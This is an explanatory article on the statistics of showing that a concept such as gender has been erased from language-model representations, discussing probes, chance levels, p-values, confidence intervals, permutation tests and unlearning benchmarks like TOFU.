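# Statistical testing for the absence of concept information after erasure

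## Why absence is harder to show than presence

Concept erasure techniques edit the vectors a machine-learning model computes internally. They aim to make a chosen attribute of the input, such as a person's gender, unpredictable from those vectors. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives two reasons for doing this. One is fairness, for instance keeping a classifier from using gender or race. The other is research into how models work, where scientists remove a piece of information and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Both uses require checking that the attribute is gone, but statisticians designed most of their familiar tools to detect that something is present.

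### Gender in biographies

Much of the work on erasure uses the same test case, gender in short professional biographies. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 of these biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to study how occupation classifiers treat men and women. The biographies cover 28 occupations, and each has a binary gender label taken from its pronouns. In one invented example from the paper, a nurse's biography mentions a university degree and years of experience in weight loss surgery and diabetes, and the classifier has to predict "nurse" from the rest of the text.

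The representation of a text like this is the vector of numbers that a language model computes for it at some layer, or successive stage, of its computation. In the widely used model BERT-base, this vector has 768 numbers. The concept is the labelled attribute that someone wants to remove from the representation, here gender.

None of the 768 numbers is labelled "gender", so researchers look for the concept with a probe, a classifier that they train to predict the concept from the representation. They score the probe on held-out data, which are examples they did not use to fit the probe or the eraser. A flexible classifier can memorise the labels of its training examples and score well on them even if the vectors are random noise. Researchers then compare the score with the chance level, which is the score a probe would reach if the representation contained no information about the concept.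 The chance level is 50% when there are equal numbers of women and men. If one group is larger, a probe can beat 50% by always predicting that group, so the chance level rises to that group's share.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report a chance level of 53.7% for gender in their biography data. Their probe predicted gender with at least 99.4% accuracy on unedited representations from three language models.

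Deleting explicitly gendered words from a text can leave enough information to predict gender better than chance. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and words such as "she", "his" and "mrs", then trained classifiers to predict gender on a sample balanced by gender within each of 21 occupations. A classifier that used only which words occur in the text reached 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network reached 68.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Words like "husband" and "mother" remained, and so many others correlate with gender that the researchers judged it infeasible to delete them all.

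Concept erasure changes the representation and leaves the text unchanged, using a fitted transformation called an eraser. Belrose and colleagues devised a linear eraser, LEACE, that works in three steps. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, flattens them along the directions that correlate with the concept labels (only one direction for a two-way concept), and then undoes the rescaling. Afterwards, the average vector for women coincides with the average vector for men, and a theorem guarantees that no linear classifier, one that adds up weighted coordinates, can beat a constant guess. The edit is small. A classifier predicting profession from BERT's representations of the biographies scored 79.3% before erasure and 77.3% after.

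Probes that combine the numbers in more complicated ways can still detect a concept after LEACE. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to 39 combinations of 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They then trained a small neural network as the probe, and it scored about 19 percentage points above chance on average.

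### One success against any number of failures

That average covers two different situations. The researchers report that linear erasure had already dealt with sycophancy, so that concept contributed little to the average, and most of the 19 points must come from gender and safety. If a probe clearly beats chance on held-out data, the information is present, no matter how many other probes fail on the same vectors. A score at chance, which is roughly what the probe got for sycophancy, has several possible explanations. The representation may not contain the concept, or the probe may have been too weak to find it. The test may also have used too few examples to distinguish luck from a small leftover, which is the amount by which the concept can still be predicted above chance after erasure.

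Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, say that an attribute has "leaked" if one can train a classifier to predict it above chance, and that it is "guarded" if one cannot. Showing that an attribute is guarded is harder than showing that it has leaked, because a single working classifier establishes a leak, while guardedness is a claim about every classifier anyone might train.

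Researchers who study image and video generators reason in the same way. *PROBE* (2026) tests text-to-video models from which developers have tried to remove a concept. It freezes the whole model and optimises only one artificial word that is fed to the text encoder, so any concept that reappears must already have been in the model. *PROBE* concludes that the erasure was incomplete if the concept reappears. If it does not, the paper concludes only that the model resists this particular kind of probing.

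Weak probes are a practical problem as well as a logical one. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while a second classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict the author's race (inferred partly from dialect) from the network's representation. The training procedure adjusted the representation to make the adversary fail. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, slightly worse than a coin toss, which would have suggested that race was gone. The researchers then trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The new classifier could learn from a fixed representation, rather than one that kept changing to make it fail.

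The result also depends on the type of probe. Simai and colleagues used three kinds of classifier to try to recover race from one of their own erased representations, again of tweets. Chance was 50.1%. A four-layer neural network got 52.9%, a support vector machine (an older method that draws a curved boundary between groups) got 56.0%, and the simplest of the three, which labels each tweet by a vote among the most similar ones, got 57.3%. If they had run only the neural network, they would have measured less than three points above chance, although the simplest classifier reached about seven.

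### 515 out of 1,000

Too few examples is the hardest of these explanations to detect from the score alone, so checking for it requires some statistics. Suppose a team runs an eraser on the biographies and trains a new probe on the result. The team then tests the probe on 1,000 held-out biographies, drawn independently from a pool with equal numbers of women and men, and the probe gets 515 right.

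The usual way to judge such a score starts from a null hypothesis, the statement a test tries to reject. Here it is that the representation and the concept are independent. For a two-way concept this amounts to saying that women's vectors and men's vectors come from the same distribution, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, worked out how a classifier behaves in that case. Each of its answers on a balanced test set is right with probability one half, so the number of correct answers follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. It averages 500 and has a standard deviation of about 15.8, which means that 515 lies less than one standard deviation above the average. The probability of a score at least that high is

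$$P(X \ge 515) = \sum_{k=515}^{1000} \binom{1000}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.18.$$

This is the p-value, or how often a score at least as high as the observed one would occur if the null hypothesis were true. It is one-sided because only scores above chance count as signs of leftover concept information. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that the calculation also treats every other assumption behind the test as true. In the example, those assumptions include that the 1,000 biographies are independent and that the team did not try several probes and report the one whose score it liked.

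Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05, which here would have required 527 correct answers. The test can produce a false positive, rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, so that the team reports a leftover that does not exist. It can also produce a false negative by missing a leftover that does exist. Power is the probability that a test detects a leftover of a stated size, and it grows with that size and with the number of examples.

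The 0.05 cut-off limits false positives to at most one in twenty when the null hypothesis is true, but it does not limit false negatives. This suits a scientist hoping to announce a discovery, for whom a false positive would be embarrassing. For a team that wants to announce that erasure has removed gender information, the harmful error is a false negative, in which the test fails to detect gender information that remains.

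With a p-value of 0.18, the team can neither reject the null hypothesis nor accept it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note in a footnote that by "accept" they mean "fail to reject". Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it, because the calculation assumes that the hypothesis is true. Halsey also cites an estimate that around half of scientific papers wrongly report a non-significant result as if it showed no effect.

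A score of 515 gives practically no reason to prefer "no leftover" over a leftover of three points. If the probe's true accuracy were 53%, it would get about 530 right on average, and 515 is exactly as far from 530 as from 500. The value that fits best is 51.5%, the accuracy the team observed. Greenland and colleagues make the general point that a large p-value often means only that the data do not discriminate among many competing hypotheses.

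A confidence interval displays the range of those hypotheses. For an observed accuracy of 0.515 on 1,000 examples, the usual approximation to the 95% interval is

$$0.515 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.515 \times 0.485}{1000}} = 0.515 \pm 0.031,$$

or about 48.4% to 54.6%. The 95% describes the procedure: if the team repeated the whole exercise many times and its assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the probe's true accuracy. It is not the probability that this one interval does. Chance, at 50%, lies inside the interval, and so does 54%. A probe that was truly right 54% of the time would score 515 or lower in about 6% of such tests, which is uncommon but hardly strange. The team's result fits no leftover at all, and it also fits a leftover of four points.

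Intervals seem to help people avoid the error. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, reports that people shown results with intervals are less likely to declare flatly that an effect is present or absent. Many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

Real erasers produce this situation too, at the same sample size. Simai and colleagues tested whether their erased representations of tweets were independent of race, using 20 separate samples of held-out tweets at each of several sizes and a cut-off of 0.05. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test rejected independence in none of the 20 samples on either dataset. With 2,000 tweets, it rejected independence in 4 of 20 on each dataset, and with 5,000, in 13 of 20 on one and 10 of 20 on the other. The eraser was the same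 at every sample size. On the unedited representations, the test rejected independence every time, even with 1,000 tweets, so 1,000 were enough to detect a strong signal. A team using 1,000 tweets per sample could therefore have gotten 20 null results from a representation that still carried information about race.

Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Replication of null results* that counting a non-significant result as success creates a perverse incentive, because researchers can then virtually always succeed by running a small enough study. Their motto is the title of a 1995 paper by the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

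### Four views of what would justify "gone"

Researchers disagree about what the team would need to show before it could say that gender is gone. Some train a fresh probe on the erased representations, as Avitan and colleagues do, and treat the concept as erased if the probe's held-out accuracy is close to chance. Others use a permutation test, which compares the real score with scores obtained after randomly shuffling the concept labels, and consider the concept gone if the real score does not stand out. Supporters of an equivalence test reverse the burden of proof. Their null hypothesis is that the remaining concept information is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, and they call the concept gone, up to that margin, only if the data reject this hypothesis. A fourth group requires a mathematical proof that the eraser removes what it should, arguing that no finite number of failed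 probes can rule out success by an untried one.

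## The view that a probe at chance is enough

Many papers that introduce an eraser rely on the simplest of these four standards, a new probe that scores close to chance.

There is a good case for using a probe at chance as the test of erasure. The check takes little compute; *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) puts it at one probe fit. It also makes erasers comparable, because the same probe and baseline can be used for any method that outputs vectors. Avitan and colleagues scored nine methods this way.

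A third argument is that gender information in a vector affects a decision only if a later component uses it, and the researcher often knows which component that is. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) wanted to stop a profession classifier from using gender. They erased gender just before the network's final layer, which is linear, so a linear probe can extract the same information as that layer.

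Finally, the claim is easy to disprove, because anyone who has the vectors and labels can refute it with one better probe.

### Projecting until the classifier fails

Ravfogel and colleagues built their eraser around this standard. They call a set of vectors guarded against a family of classifiers if no member of the family predicts the concept better than always naming the most common label. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), aims at this for linear classifiers. For a two-way concept, it trains a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, then subtracts from every representation $x$ the part that lies along $w$:

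$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$

Now $w \cdot x' = 0$ for every input, so the classifier gives the same answer for everyone.

One round is rarely enough. In Jiang's example, a representation stores the concept's value twice, as $(y, y)$, and the classifier uses the first coordinate. The projection leaves $(0, y)$, so the old classifier fails, but a new one can still predict $y$ from the second coordinate. INLP therefore repeatedly trains a new classifier on the projected vectors and projects again. Ravfogel and colleagues say this continues until no new classifier succeeds, although their written algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input. They used 35 rounds for word vectors and 300 for BERT's representations of the biographies.

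On the word vectors, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A small neural network trained on the same erased vectors still reached 85.0%, which the researchers expected because INLP targets only linear information. A nonlinear support vector machine, however, scored at chance, so here too the result depended on the type of probe.

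INLP is now mainly a baseline. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection protects against linear classifiers about as well as INLP does.

Some of the contrary evidence comes from measures that train no probe. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, applied a different linear eraser, RLACE, to BERT's word representations. The accuracy of a linear probe fell from 99.95% to 48.7%. But a standard score for how strongly male and female words associate with career and family fell only from 1.17 to 1.13, where values above 0.8 count as high. The correlation between a word's gender bias and that of its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601. These findings are consistent with the linear result, but they show that a linear probe at chance may be weak evidence about the rest of the geometry. A defender can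 reply that the convention worked as intended, because better evidence overturned the broader claim.

Jiang uses INLP to test whether small sequence models need a piece of information to do their task. In one task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd. Jiang's probe is a logistic regression on standardised representations, trained on 80% of the sequences and tested on the other 20%. The fit can run for up to 10,000 iterations, and Jiang marks a case as failed if it does not converge, which prevents a half-trained probe from being mistaken for evidence of erasure. INLP removes one direction at a time until no linear probe beats chance, up to a cap of 100 directions in models with 128-dimensional vectors.

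The procedure often reached its cap of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. This happened in at least one of the four runs for 12 of the 15 combinations of task and model. In one type of model on the odd-or-even task, the probe still averaged 85.9% accuracy at that point, against a chance level of 50%. With larger pretrained models, Jiang raised the cap to 256, and only 4 of 16 runs reached chance. Jiang calls the erasures that didn't reach chance partial and reports the accuracy that remained, so an eraser can at least fail this standard.

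The argument about users holds only if the probe is at least as capable as whatever will use the vectors, and that condition failed in one run. After INLP had removed 23 directions, a new linear probe scored 51.4% on the odd-or-even task, close to chance. The rest of the network, which was the user here, still solved the task from the edited vectors, so they must have carried the answer in a form that the linear probe could not use.

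### Distance from the majority rate

Avitan and colleagues use a stronger probe, a two-layer neural network with 128 hidden units. They train it for 200 steps, or fewer if it stops improving on validation data. They measure leakage as the accuracy of a new probe minus the share of the most common label, in percentage points, and count a concept as "at chance" if the leakage is within half a point of zero. Each language-model test uses 2,400 held-out texts, and each test on photographs of faces uses 300 images.

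An eraser could reach zero leakage by destroying other information in the vectors, so the researchers also limit how far accuracy may fall on a second attribute, such as profession. With a limit of five points, their best method, MANCE++, averaged 0.0 points of leakage and was at chance in 34 of the 38 language-model settings where it stayed within the limit. LEACE averaged 18.6 points and was at chance in 5 of 39. For gender, MANCE++ reached chance on 12 of 13 language models, while the strongest earlier method, Obliviator, reached it on none.

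The way the researchers choose which results to report favours low scores. MANCE++ edits the vectors over up to 60 rounds. The researchers score the successive versions on the test data and, for each limit, report the version whose leakage is closest to zero. They use the validation data only to decide when to stop training a probe, so they select the version and score it on the same test examples.

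The example of the 1,000 biographies shows how much this can matter. Suppose erasure has stalled, and the probe's true accuracy stays at 53% however many more rounds the team runs. A single test on 1,000 biographies gives 500 or fewer correct answers about 3% of the time. If the team tests after each of 35 rounds, using 1,000 new biographies each time, and stops as soon as the score touches 500, the probability that it stops with an apparent success is

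$$1 - (1 - 0.031)^{35} \approx 0.67.$$

In practice the rounds usually share one test set, so their scores are correlated and the effect is weaker than this, though still in the same direction. INLP has the same problem if the score reported in the paper is also the one that ended the process.

Defenders can point to the size of the differences. On 2,400 texts, chance variation in accuracy has a standard deviation of about one point, so luck cannot explain the gap between 18.6 points and 0.0. But luck can easily determine whether a setting falls within half a point of zero, so the counts of settings "at chance" are less trustworthy than the averages. The face tests are noisier because half a point of 300 images is one or two photographs. The remedy is to score the selected version again on examples not used to select it, which requires one more probe fit.

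### Ninety per cent accuracy with information left over

A different problem would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose 10% of people have some attribute, and the erased representation still reveals which half of the data a person belongs to. In the first half 15% have the attribute, and in the second half 5% do. The representation and the attribute are therefore dependent, since someone in the first half is three times as likely to have it as someone in the second.

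The most accurate classifier answers "no" for everyone, because even in the first half, 85% of people lack the attribute. It is right 90% of the time, which is the majority rate, so the leakage is zero and the vectors meet Ravfogel and colleagues' definition of guarded.

A score that uses the ranking of people does detect the difference. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the attribute gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. Among people with the attribute, 75% are in the first half, compared with 47.2% of those without it. A probe that gives everyone in the first half the higher score therefore has

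$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - 0.472) \approx 0.64.$$

The usual reply is to keep the probe and change the score. A team can report AUROC or balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each group), or test on equal numbers from each group, as Elazar and Goldberg did with their tweets. Jiang reports both balanced and ordinary accuracy for a task with very uneven labels, where the two differed by as much as 0.55. Changing the score takes almost no extra work and matters most for rare attributes. The biographies are close enough to evenly split by gender that ordinary accuracy is much less misleading there.

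### A large p-value as a pass

Some researchers use a significance test to decide what counts as close to chance, and read a non-significant result as success. Ravfogel and colleagues did this in one part of their evaluation. After erasing gender from word vectors, they tested three associations between gendered names and topics such as career and family, got p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761, and concluded that the strong association no longer existed.

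The practice is most formal in machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. The researchers train a language model on all 200 authors, then use an unlearning method to try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, they train a second model that never sees those authors.

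For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues calculate how probable some wrong answers are under the model, relative to a paraphrase of the right one. This gives one set of ratios for the unlearned model and another for the comparison model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap $D$ between the two cumulative distributions, which show the share of ratios below each value. The benchmark's "forget quality" is the p-value of this test. They take a high p-value as a sign of strong forgetting and use 0.05 as the threshold.

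The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the gap. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) writes out the full formula. When both models answer the same $n$ questions and the p-value is small, it reduces to approximately

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

Because $n$ is in the exponent, the same gap can pass on a small forget set and fail badly on a large one. The full formula gives these values for TOFU's three sizes:

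| Authors to forget | Questions | p-value for a gap of 0.15 | Largest gap that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.76 | about 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.02 | about 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0002 | about 0.10 |

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) had this problem with their own method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. On their smallest Llama model, the method scored 0.77 when the task was to forget 2 authors and 0.0014 when it was to forget 10. They note that forgetting more authors is harder, and that a sample five times as large also gives the test more power and lowers every p-value. The formula can roughly separate these two causes. The scores correspond to gaps of about 0.15 and 0.19, so the method did somewhat worse on the larger task. But even a gap of 0.15 would have failed the test on that task, with a p-value of 0.02.

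*Nullify* (2026) reports p-values of 0.96 for 10 forgotten authors and 0.58 for 20, and concludes that its method restores indistinguishability from the comparison model. With 200 and 400 questions, those values correspond to gaps of about 0.05 and 0.055, so the forgetting was almost equally good, although 0.96 looks far better than 0.58. The small gaps are decent evidence for the method and would have been more informative than the p-values.

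Ordinary probes behave the same way, as the tests on tweets showed. If a probe's true accuracy is 53%, a test at the 0.05 level fails to reject the null hypothesis about 41% of the time on 1,000 balanced examples and about 78% of the time on 250.

A model can also pass because it is broken. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) reports that an unlearning method called RMU scored 0.532 for forgetting 10 authors, well above the threshold, while scoring zero for general usefulness. TOFU's designers foresaw this problem, so the benchmark reports usefulness alongside forget quality.

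*DP2Unlearning* (2025) defends the 0.05 threshold by arguing that, with a dataset of 4,000 instances, it detects meaningful differences without reacting to trivial ones. The concern about trivial differences has some force, because a very sensitive test can fail a model that has nothing to forget. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) found that such tests reject even models that researchers retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, if they changed the batch size or halved the number of training steps. But 4,000 is the number of questions in all of TOFU, and the benchmark computes forget quality on the forget set, which has at most 400. Defending the threshold this way also requires saying how large a meaningful difference is, which a p-value threshold does not specify.

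The defenders' most modest reply is that they promised only a measurement. Avitan and colleagues say that their leakage scores describe a fixed probe protocol and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. Ravfogel and colleagues leave verification to the user. A measurement is enough for ranking erasers, because a difference of 18 points is informative whatever score corresponds to complete erasure. But a user who has to decide whether gender is gone from a particular set of vectors also needs to know how much gender information the test could have missed.

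## The view that a permutation test should decide

Avitan and colleagues chose their half-point limit for "at chance" themselves. Supporters of permutation tests prefer to measure how far scores vary from chance level by luck. They rerun the whole analysis several hundred times, shuffling the concept labels each time so that any remaining link between labels and vectors is accidental. The resulting scores show what this probe produces on these vectors when there is no concept information to find.

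*Permutation Tests for Classification* (Golland and Fischl, 2003) demonstrates the method on brain scans, which pose the same difficulty as language-model representations because each example is a long list of numbers and examples are scarce. One of its studies tested whether a classifier could tell 50 people with Alzheimer's disease from 50 healthy people by the thickness of the cortex. Calculating a p-value from a standard formula would have required a model of how such measurements are distributed, but shuffling the labels does not.

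The binomial calculation for the 1,000 biographies needed no such model either, but it required a finished probe and a separate set of test examples. Researchers with little data often use cross-validation instead, where each part of the data serves in turn as the test set while the probe trains on the rest. The scores depend on one another, and Golland and Fischl point out that estimating their variance would take extensive modelling. Shuffled runs have the same dependence, so they can be compared fairly with the real run.

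Cross-validation can even move the chance level. Suppose a probe has learned nothing and always predicts the majority label of its training data. The dataset has biographies of 500 women and 500 men, and each biography is left out in turn for testing. When a woman's is left out, men are the majority among the other 999, so the probe wrongly predicts "man". The reverse happens for every man, so the probe scores 0%. This looks bizarre next to a theoretical chance level of 50%, but every run with shuffled labels also scores 0%.

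A permutation test can also account for tuning. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia* classified types of dementia from brain-wave recordings and repeated the entire procedure, including the choice of features and settings, for each of 1,000 shuffles. The shuffled labels therefore gained any advantage from this search that the real labels did.

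### From shuffles to a p-value

For an erased representation, the test goes as follows:

1. Fit the eraser on one set of examples and apply it to a second set.
2. Train a probe on part of the second set, score it on the rest, and record the score.
3. Shuffle the concept labels of the second set. The vectors stay the same, and so do the numbers of women and men.
4. Train a new probe on the shuffled labels and score it in the same way, repeating any tuning.
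5. Do steps 3 and 4 $B$ times, and let $b$ be the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.
6. Calculate

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the real labels are one more random assignment of labels to vectors, so the real score is equally likely to have any rank among all $1+B$ scores. With 999 shuffles, a p-value of 0.05 or less requires the real score to be among the top 50 of 1,000, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the team's case, which is simple enough for the binomial formula, about 180 of 999 shuffles would match or exceed the 515 correct answers, which gives the same p-value as the formula, 0.18.

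The 1s added to the numerator and denominator count the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. Golland and Fischl's version left them out, so it gave a p-value of zero whenever no shuffle did as well as the real labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the formula with the 1s and notes that it controls false positives for any number of shuffles. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100. With only ten shuffles, the p-value could never fall below 0.09, so every eraser would pass a test for absence.

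Golland and Fischl's results show that a null result can mislead even with 10,000 shuffles. When they trained on 40 people and tested on 10, the classifier was 70% accurate, with a p-value of 0.17. When they tested on 40 people, it was 71% accurate, with a p-value of 0.007. Someone who read 0.17 as "no difference" would have concluded that Alzheimer's disease has no detectable effect on the cortex. Golland and Fischl call statistical significance a weaker guarantee than a bound on the true error. Their null hypothesis is only that the chosen family of classifiers cannot learn to predict the labels.

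### What to shuffle, and when

Step 4 trains a new probe for every shuffle. A faster version trains one probe on the real labels and shuffles only the labels of the test examples. This is a valid test of whether that probe's predictions match the labels better than chance, provided the test examples weren't used to train or choose the probe. Cross-validation violates this condition because every example helps train the probes that score other examples.

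Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured the false-positive rate of a similar shortcut. Braun uses probes to look for signs that a language model saw benchmark questions during training. In simulations where the null hypothesis was true, with a cut-off of 0.05, resampling the questions but keeping the fitted probe rejected it in 3.0% to 8.7% of runs, depending on the setting. Shuffling and retraining rejected it in 2.0% to 2.5%.

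Retraining the probe on shuffled labels can be fast. Braun's probe is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Its predictions are the list of labels multiplied by a matrix that depends on the vectors and the data split but not on the labels, so each shuffle takes only one multiplication. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. This shortcut does not work for logistic regression or neural networks.

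Related examples need more care. Suppose the team's 1,000 test vectors come from 100 people with ten biographies each, and the vectors reveal who the person is but nothing about gender. A probe will tend to give all ten biographies of a person the same answer, so its score varies like 100 coin tosses and not like 1,000. A score of 55% is then unremarkable, with a p-value of about 0.18. But if the team shuffles labels biography by biography, the shuffled scores cluster much more tightly around 50%, and the p-value for 55% drops to about 0.001. The team would report a leftover that does not exist. It should shuffle the labels among people, so that each person's ten biographies keep a common label. (Shuffling only within each occupation would answer another question, whether the vectors reveal gender beyond what occupation does.)

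Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, shuffled by group in this way. They trained a probe on a language model's vectors to predict whether a piece of evidence favours a causal claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved or concerns a different claim. Their 144 training prompts came from 18 scenarios. In each of 1,000 shuffles, they drew one random relabelling per scenario, such as turning every "favours" into "challenges", and applied it to all of that scenario's prompts. After each shuffle, they retrained the probe and scored it on an unshuffled test set.

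Shuffling by group prevents false alarms, but it also reduces the number of possible shuffles. If all the biographies come from three women and three men, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05 however many biographies each person has.

### The best layer of many

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one, which raises the score even when the labels are meaningless. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained linear probes to tell correct from incorrect medical answers in four language models. They tested each model on four writing styles, including textbook prose and clinical notes. As a sanity check, they shuffled the training labels, retrained the probes and scored them on the real test labels.

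The shuffled-label probes had an average AUROC of 0.488 across all layers, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But at the best layer for each combination of model and style, the average was about 0.56 and the highest was 0.622. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers in the test set, sampling error alone gives AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.04. A value of 0.622 would therefore be rare for a single probe, but is much less surprising as the highest of well over a hundred.

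With the real labels, the best layers reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77, too high for luck in choosing a layer to undermine Mishra and colleagues' conclusion that the models represent correctness. Scores are lower after erasure, so whether information appears to remain can depend on the choice of baseline. Shuffled labels exceeded a best-layer AUROC of 0.60 in 2 of 16 combinations, so a score of 0.60 is weaker evidence of remaining information than a baseline of 0.488 would suggest.

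The solution is to make the same choice inside each shuffle. If $A_\ell(y)$ is the probe's score at layer $\ell$ with labels $y$, the test compares the real value of $\max_\ell A_\ell(y)$ with

$$T^{(b)} = \max_\ell A_\ell\big(y^{(b)}\big),$$

where $y^{(b)}$ is the $b$-th shuffled set of labels. Researchers who studied sleep apnoea with brain scans did this in *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea*. They trained their classifier with ten different numbers of features and kept the highest of the ten accuracies in each of 10,000 shuffles. A team that tries three kinds of probe has to do the same with the best of the three.

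In most research this correction makes a claim harder to support, but here it makes the claim easier to support because the team wants a null result. The more layers and probes the team includes, the higher the shuffled maxima become, and the larger a leftover at any one layer must be before the test detects it. A team could therefore get a null result by adding layers where nobody expects to find gender. Naming a few layers in advance and reporting each one's score would prevent this.

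The test also accounts only for the steps it repeats. Braun estimated a baseline from a random split of comparison questions, subtracted it from each layer's score, and at first kept it fixed across shuffles. When re-estimated with other random splits, the baseline varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled scores. When Braun included this variation, the p-value of the study's only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

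### Why the eraser's own examples give a false pass

The first step of the procedure fits the eraser on separate data, and the test fails without that separation. Suppose the team fits LEACE to 5,000 biographies and then runs the permutation test on the same 5,000. For the real labels, LEACE has made the women's average vector exactly equal to the men's. When the team shuffles the labels, the new "women" and "men" are random groups whose averages differ slightly by chance. A linear probe can therefore use a difference in averages for every shuffle, but not for the real labels.

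Suppose the probe is a linear regression, scored by its $R^2$ on the examples it was fitted to. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the labels that the regression explains. With the real labels, $R^2$ is zero. With shuffled labels it averages $r/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $r$ is the number of independent directions in the vectors. LEACE removes one of BERT's 768 directions, so with 5,000 examples the average is $767/4999$, or about 0.15. Every shuffle gives a higher $R^2$ than the real labels, so $b = B$ and $p = 1$.

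Cross-validation within the same 5,000 biographies does not help. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the women's and the men's average vectors. If the team trains on 80% of the biographies and tests on 20%, with the same share of women in both parts, LEACE's exact balance implies

$$0.8\,\delta_{\text{train}} + 0.2\,\delta_{\text{test}} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta_{\text{test}} = -4\,\delta_{\text{train}}.$$

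Any direction that separates women from men in the training part separates them the opposite way in the test part, four times as strongly. A linear probe therefore tends to score below 50% with the real labels, but averages about 50% with shuffled labels. The p-value is near 1, and would be even if the eraser worked poorly on new biographies.

The eraser used the real labels to edit the vectors, so those labels are no longer exchangeable with shuffled ones. The team could restore exchangeability by refitting the eraser to each shuffled set of labels, but it would then be testing the wrong null hypothesis, that the unedited vectors were independent of gender, which is already known to be false.

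*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* reports a related bias in brain imaging. The researchers removed the influence of background variables from the training and test data together, although the correction should be learned from the training data alone. The correlation between predicted and actual values fell by 0.09 for a reasoning test, 0.06 for attention problems and 0.02 for age. Concept erasure removes the quantity being predicted rather than background variables, so there is reason to expect a stronger bias.

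On biographies that were not used to fit the eraser, the eraser is a fixed function that doesn't depend on their labels, so shuffling those labels gives a valid test again. The two averages no longer match exactly, because LEACE estimated them from the fitting sample, and the test can detect remaining concept information that it would miss on the fitting data.

### Control tasks and random networks

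Researchers use two other random baselines that are easy to confuse with shuffled labels. One is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to test whether a high score reflects the representation or the probe's capacity to memorise. They draw one random label for each word in the vocabulary and use it wherever the word occurs. If they give "dog" the label "verb", every "dog" in the training and test data has that label. A probe can memorise each word's label and then score well on new sentences, which is impossible with shuffled labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the control task as assigning random labels to inputs, which also describes a shuffle.

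Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, a small neural network reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the control task.

Low selectivity does not show that the concept information is absent. A neural network probe was 92.3% accurate at finding the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on, but its selectivity was slightly negative because it was 93.0% accurate on the control version of the task.

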